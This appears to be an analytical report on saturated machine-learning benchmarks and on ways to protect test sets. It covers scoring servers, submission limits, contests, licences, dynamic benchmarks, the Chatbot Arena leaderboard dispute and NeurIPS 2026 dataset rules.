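A model can score near the maximum on a benchmark and still be unreliable at the ability the benchmark appears to measure. When Volkov and colleagues cut ImageNet's validation images into 96,051 tight crops, one for each marked object or group, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. Some drop was inevitable, because many crops are tiny and the model had trained on whole photographs. But accuracy also fell to 78% on larger crops that kept most of the image and contained exactly one marked object. Much of the model's success on whole images seems to depend on an object's surroundings, or on having several objects to choose from.

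Recent general-purpose models have a related weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half include an image. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times.

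The usual score is the share of single attempts that are right, and the top five models reached 96–98%. A stricter score estimates the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in all. For one question with c right answers out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. A single mistake in six lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or one-third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score.

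On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%. If their mistakes had been scattered independently over all the questions, the average would have been about 60%, so their failures cluster on particular questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three variants drew 11 wrong answers in total.

About 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on the vision questions, at 90.2%, compared with 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

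The team chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these failure rates do not describe everyday use. They also do not show that people see more reliably overall. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models did on the full set, and nobody asked them the same question six times. The clearest contrast is that people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, while the models did the opposite. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

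### Why researchers keep using solved datasets

Volkov and colleagues write that ImageNet accuracy is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition. Habit is one reason, but a saturated dataset is also still useful for several purposes that do not involve distinguishing between the best models.

One use of a saturated benchmark is to check that a new idea works at all. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) presents a network based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. The network reached 60–67% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 69% of a standard ResNet-18 trained in the same way. This is far from any record, but it shows that this unusual design can learn 1,000 categories. MNIST and CIFAR-10, which also suit teaching, allow even quicker checks, and a network that fails on MNIST almost certainly has a bug.

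ImageNet also still separates small models. *ReGLA* (2026) compares networks meant for phones, and its own models score 76.4% with about three million parameters and 80.9% with about ten million. Models this small score far enough below the ceiling that a one-point gain is informative. CIFAR-10 similarly remains useful in speed contests like Jordan's, which compare training times instead of accuracy.

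Existing scores also attract researchers to a benchmark, especially those in small labs. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) justifies using ImageNet by saying that it allows fair comparison across methods and institutions.

These uses mislead when researchers treat the results as evidence about the leading models. An improvement from 99.5% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10 means ten more images classified correctly, in a test set with about 54 doubtful labels. A gain of half a percentage point among the top ImageNet scores may come from imitating its labels. A method that works on MNIST may fail on photographs, because MNIST digits are centred, scaled to the same size and free of background.

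### How much openness contributes

A benchmark can saturate even when its test answers are not public. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell to 2.25% by 2017, although the organisers withheld the test labels. The training and validation images were open, so anyone could learn from them which designs worked.

Humanity's First Exam is a purer case. Its 544 questions were written between May and July 2026, and only 112 have since been published. Of the 18 models it tested, 16 came out after the writing ended. Even so, the best models got nearly 98% of single attempts right within months. The models cannot have gained much from earlier exposure to the questions, so most of that score must reflect real ability, even if that ability is not fully consistent.

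Older benchmarks have usually been tested with better models and worked on by more people, which explains saturation better than age alone. Free training data contributes to both by letting more researchers look for improvements. Openness therefore probably brought MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to their ceilings sooner, though indirectly and mostly through real progress.

The direct effect of public test answers appears small compared with the overall gains in accuracy. Test-set reuse inflated ImageNet scores by at most about five points, while top-1 accuracy has risen by more than 30 since AlexNet. Near the ceiling, though, even slight inflation can be as large as the remaining differences between models. On MNIST, the best model that Yadav and Bottou tested made about eight more mistakes per 10,000 digits on the recovered set than on the official one. The record error rate has fallen by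 only slightly more than that since 2012.

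## Keeping training data open while protecting the test

Researchers can protect a test set without closing the whole dataset. They can release the training images and withhold the test labels, or withhold the test images as well. They can also publish everything and replace the test set from time to time. These arrangements differ in how well they prevent tuning on the test set and in the burden they place on organisers and users.

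### Scoring servers and submission limits

PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising everyday objects in photographs, ran from 2005 to 2012 and at first made its test answers public. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, the organisers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report that after they published the 2007 answers, they saw some evidence that researchers were using the test images to choose settings and reporting only the best result.

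The organisers considered two alternatives. The first was to run contestants' software themselves, so that nobody else saw the test images. This was the safest choice, but the programs needed different languages and hardware, and running them all would have taken a great deal of computing power. The second, which they used from 2008, was to publish the test images without answers and score the predictions that contestants sent back.

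Contestants had the test images for about three months. They ran their models on their own machines and uploaded the predictions to a server, which calculated the scores. The rules allowed one entry per method, and a team that submitted several had to pick one before learning any of their scores. A team could still have labelled the test images by hand or compared settings by eye, so the organisers relied partly on honesty and the short time available.

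The ImageNet competition also had a scoring server, with a limit of two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to get round the limit. The team made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the team's submissions were made within five days in March.

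The organisers saw two unfair advantages in this. The team could pick the best of many nearly identical models, which the organisers called a small but potentially significant gain, and it could use test results to decide which ideas to develop. The first advantage can be estimated from Baidu's claimed error rate, which Netimperative gives as 4.58%. On 100,000 test images, that rate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good models that made independent mistakes, luck would put the best about 2.7 standard errors, or 0.18 points, ahead of the average. Baidu's models were probably similar, which would make the gain smaller. The second advantage is harder to limit because it affects every later model.

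ImageNet's organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others and asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months. Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf, called the extra submissions a mistake and added a note to its paper. Engadget complained in *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that the apology did not explain how the mistake had happened.

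A submission limit works only if the organiser knows who is submitting. According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*, users of the contest's server must register with a university or company email address, which makes it harder for one person to open several accounts. The rule also shuts out anyone without such an address.

### Competitions with a final test

A two-stage competition, like those of Netflix and Kaggle, decides the winner on test examples that did not count towards the running leaderboard. WebVision, a contest in classifying images with models trained on web data, had a development phase of just over three months, followed by a separate test phase. During the development phase, participants could make up to ten submissions, which the server scored on half of the test data.

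Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions should set the standard for testing generative models. These models train on so much of the web that outsiders can hardly tell whether their training data included a published test. Sculley and colleagues therefore treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a company's model over the internet. In a competition, thousands of teams can face a new test at the same time, and the organiser can run their models on machines with no network connection.

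The safest test is one that does not yet exist when teams submit. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. For the Konwinski Prize, organisers froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software problems that programmers had reported in the meantime.

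The argument is strong for models whose training data outsiders cannot check. It is weaker for image classifiers trained on a fixed set, where years of reuse did surprisingly little harm, as Sculley and colleagues acknowledge. They all did this work at Kaggle, which runs such contests, and they describe leaks in contests too. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could work out the answers from the timestamps.

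Contests also end, so later models cannot be tested under the same conditions. Outsiders cannot reproduce a score on data they never receive. Sculley and colleagues are willing to give up reproducibility to get a test that is new to every model.

They also reply to the objection that deadlines cut off good ideas. Combining Kaggle entries hardly improved on the top entries alone, which suggests that the teams had already got nearly everything they could out of the data. By contrast, when Everingham and colleagues combined the 2012 image classification entries from PASCAL VOC, the result was noticeably better than any single entry.

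### Test-only licences and renewed test sets

A licence can forbid training on a test set even when its images and labels are public. ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects published in 2019, includes its labels, so users can score their own models. Its licence forbids them to tune any model's parameters on the photographs. Anyone who posts one online must keep the one-pixel red border around it, so that people who gather training images from the web can recognise it.

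This takes the organisers little effort and lets anyone study a model's mistakes. But a licence restrains only people who read and respect it. Someone could also compare 50 versions of a model on the pictures and report the best, and what happened with PASCAL VOC in 2007 suggests that some people would do this.

Replacing the test limits how long leaked answers stay useful. Until 2008, PASCAL VOC's organisers made an entirely new dataset each year, so scores from different years were not comparable. From 2009 they added new images to the old ones, which stayed in their original training or test sets. They could then measure progress over several years by, for example, scoring a 2012 method on the 2009 test images. But because the old test images were part of the current test, a score on an old edition revealed part of the current score. The server therefore limited submissions for earlier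 years too.

LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, takes its questions from recent sources such as news articles and research papers, and keeps the newest questions private. Sculley and colleagues point out that such benchmarks are expensive to maintain, that many subjects have no steady supply of new material, and that organisers may make the test harder or easier without meaning to. New photographs are plentiful, but someone has to select and label them, and small differences in selection can make a test much harder, as happened with ImageNetV2.

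### Benchmarks that add what models get wrong

A dynamic benchmark grows by adding examples that current models get wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) presents a platform for building such benchmarks for language tasks. People write examples meant to fool a model. Researchers add these to the dataset and train a better model for the next round. The benchmark is meant to keep changing so that it does not saturate.

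Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that progress can stall after three rounds of collecting data and training a model. They assume that people can find all of a model's mistakes, and that in each round researchers can train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. In the simplest version, each round's data combines, in equal parts, the original examples and the examples each earlier model got wrong. A vote across the models' predictions then decides the final label for each example.

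Suppose ε is 1%, so the first model is wrong on 1% of the original examples. Half of the second model's data consists of the first model's mistakes. If the second model is wrong on 1% of the whole mixture, it can be wrong on at most 2% of those mistakes, so the two models fail together on at most 0.02% of the original examples. With a third model, the majority is wrong only where at least two of the three fail:

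error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

The three terms are for the first and second models, the first and third, and the second and third. For ε = 1%, the total is 0.11%, about a ninth of the first model's error rate.

More rounds may not help. By the hundredth round, each earlier model's mistakes make up only about 1% of the data, so a new model can repeat all of one earlier model's mistakes and still meet the 1% target. Shirali and colleagues showed that, however the organiser weights the mixture, there are cases in which the error stays on the order of ε². Wrong labels make this worse, because a good model's correct answers on mislabelled examples are counted as mistakes, and the dataset gradually fills with those examples. Running several dynamic benchmarks and combining their models can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but this is much harder to organise.

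These are worst cases, though simulations on two popular datasets also showed the same barrier. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), researchers paid people to write 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds, all meant to mislead a language model. People fooled a regularly updated model less and less often, but fooled an unchanged model about as often throughout. The updates seem to have helped well beyond three rounds. The researchers stopped at 20 because the models' validation accuracy had begun to level off.

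### Hidden mistakes and organisers who stop

When an organiser keeps the test labels private, outside researchers can't check them for errors. Northcutt and colleagues could look for wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set because both the images and the labels were public.

Studying a model's mistakes also requires the test answers. In 2012 Derek Hoiem and colleagues published a detailed analysis of the errors two object detectors made on the 2007 PASCAL VOC test set, the last one with public answers. Everingham and colleagues, who held the later answers, did a similar analysis for 2009 and 2012, which outsiders could not have done from the scores alone. They found that detectors had become less likely to confuse one kind of object with another, but that a growing share of their top-ranked detections contained only background.

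One compromise is to publish only part of the test. Half of the examples in FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for language models, are public. Outsiders can inspect these, and the organisers can compare a model's scores on the two halves. A much higher score on the public half suggests that the model was trained on it.

Somebody also has to keep the server running. PASCAL VOC's organisers promised to do so after the contest ended in 2012, but few research projects have money for work that produces no new papers. If organisers shut a server down without publishing the test answers, nobody can score a new model on that test.

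Even a site that only collects published scores can disappear. Papers With Code closed in July 2025. Koch and colleagues had used its records to study how research concentrates on a few datasets. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that Meta, which owned the site, shut it down without notice around 24 July. The address then led to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, and the leaderboards were gone. CodeSOTA has an interest in emphasizing the loss because it presents itself as the successor. But its second article, *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, points readers to an archive of the old data and to other services that each replace part of the site.

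One replacement comes from Niels Rogge of Hugging Face. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, a 2026 post under the name nielz_r, he describes using AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards, and checking the results himself. At that point he had covered only influential papers he already knew held top scores. The leaderboards can be recovered because the scores are still in the papers, which would not contain the answers to a hidden test.

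### Unequal access to a leaderboard

An organiser who controls a test can also give some users more access than others. The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models with no fixed test set. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their matches.

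*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million matches and 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model, then published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any.

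Companies whose models appear in more matches receive more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The team also found that the operators had almost stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

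The team entered two identical copies of a model to see how much a second try would help. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere, where several of Singh's team worked, to test nine versions. The two copies' scores differed by less than the margin of error. ArenaHard is weak evidence about human votes because it is a fixed set of 500 questions that a language model marks. LMArena put the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

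The main objection still holds despite the margin of error, because a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of chance difference. The two copies had margins of about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points above their average, enough to win 53% of matches instead of 50%. This is closer to LMArena's estimate than to the largest figure from Singh and colleagues' simulation. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from twenty in another, and LMArena is right that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes.

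Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard that LMArena runs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena did not address companies picking their best score in its first reply. Willison (2025) also quotes a statement from LMArena about a separate problem with Llama 4, which said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model had been customised to please human voters.

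Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several versions in private, but a score from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The operators also now keep a public list of retired models. These changes should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, but not the advantage of receiving more data, since the operators still share conversations from each private test with the company whose model was tested.

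### What a leading conference requires

Conferences can push researchers to release data because researchers want to publish there. In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its datasets track "Evaluations & Datasets" and updated its rules. When authors submit a paper with new data, NeurIPS requires them to put the data online where reviewers can get it without contacting them. If the paper is accepted, the data must be public by the deadline for the final version, or the conference may remove the paper from its proceedings.

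Authors can host their data themselves or use one of the four recommended hosts, Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML. The NeurIPS guidelines list storage limits of 200 gigabytes to one terabyte per dataset on these sites. CIFAR-10 fits easily within those limits, but the images in LAION-5B far exceed them. If a dataset is larger than four gigabytes, authors must include a small sample for reviewers to inspect.

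Each dataset also needs a description in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format, covering the files, their structure and the licence. Authors must now also describe the dataset's known gaps and biases, any personal information it contains, where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it can validly measure. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warn that the conference will flag submissions without this information. CIFAR-10 would not meet these rules because it names no licence.

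NeurIPS (2026) allows two main exceptions to full release. Authors can keep part of a test set private to prevent contamination, as long as the public part is the paper's main contribution. They can also restrict access when this serves the public good, for example with sensitive medical data, but the process of applying for access must be quick, open to a large section of the public and likely to last for many years. Authors who restrict access for other reasons risk rejection without review.

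The rules address several problems that have made older datasets hard to use, including missing licences and files hosted on personal websites. But they apply only to new datasets at one conference, and a dataset's description can be complete and still contain errors.

### Choosing an arrangement

None of these arrangements prevents saturation. The best one depends on what the test is for, and some are easier for a small lab to afford.

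| Arrangement | Suits | What it asks of a small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Public test answers | Teaching, quick checks, studying errors | A download and honest reporting |
| Test-only licence | Trying a finished model on unfamiliar pictures | Self-restraint |
| Hidden answers with a server | Comparing many methods on one task over several years | An accepted email address and careful use of a few submissions |
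| Two-stage competition | A fair ranking at one moment | Working to a deadline, and sometimes packaging the model to run elsewhere |
| Renewed test set | Models whose training data outsiders cannot check | Rerunning its own model and older ones on each edition |
| Dynamic benchmark | Finding the weaknesses of current models | Retraining in every round |
| Public voting | Comparing chatbots on everyday questions | Keeping a model available while at least 1,000 votes come in |

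Running a benchmark takes more resources than using one. A dynamic benchmark needs people to write new examples in every round, and a contest that accepts software needs machines to run it. A small lab publishing an image benchmark could release the training set and a labelled test set, and keep a second test set, collected in the same way, private. It could score other people's predictions on the private images once or twice a year, which takes an ordinary computer and a few hours of work. It could also leave a copy of the answers with a university library, to be opened when the lab stops maintaining the benchmark, so that others could keep using the test.
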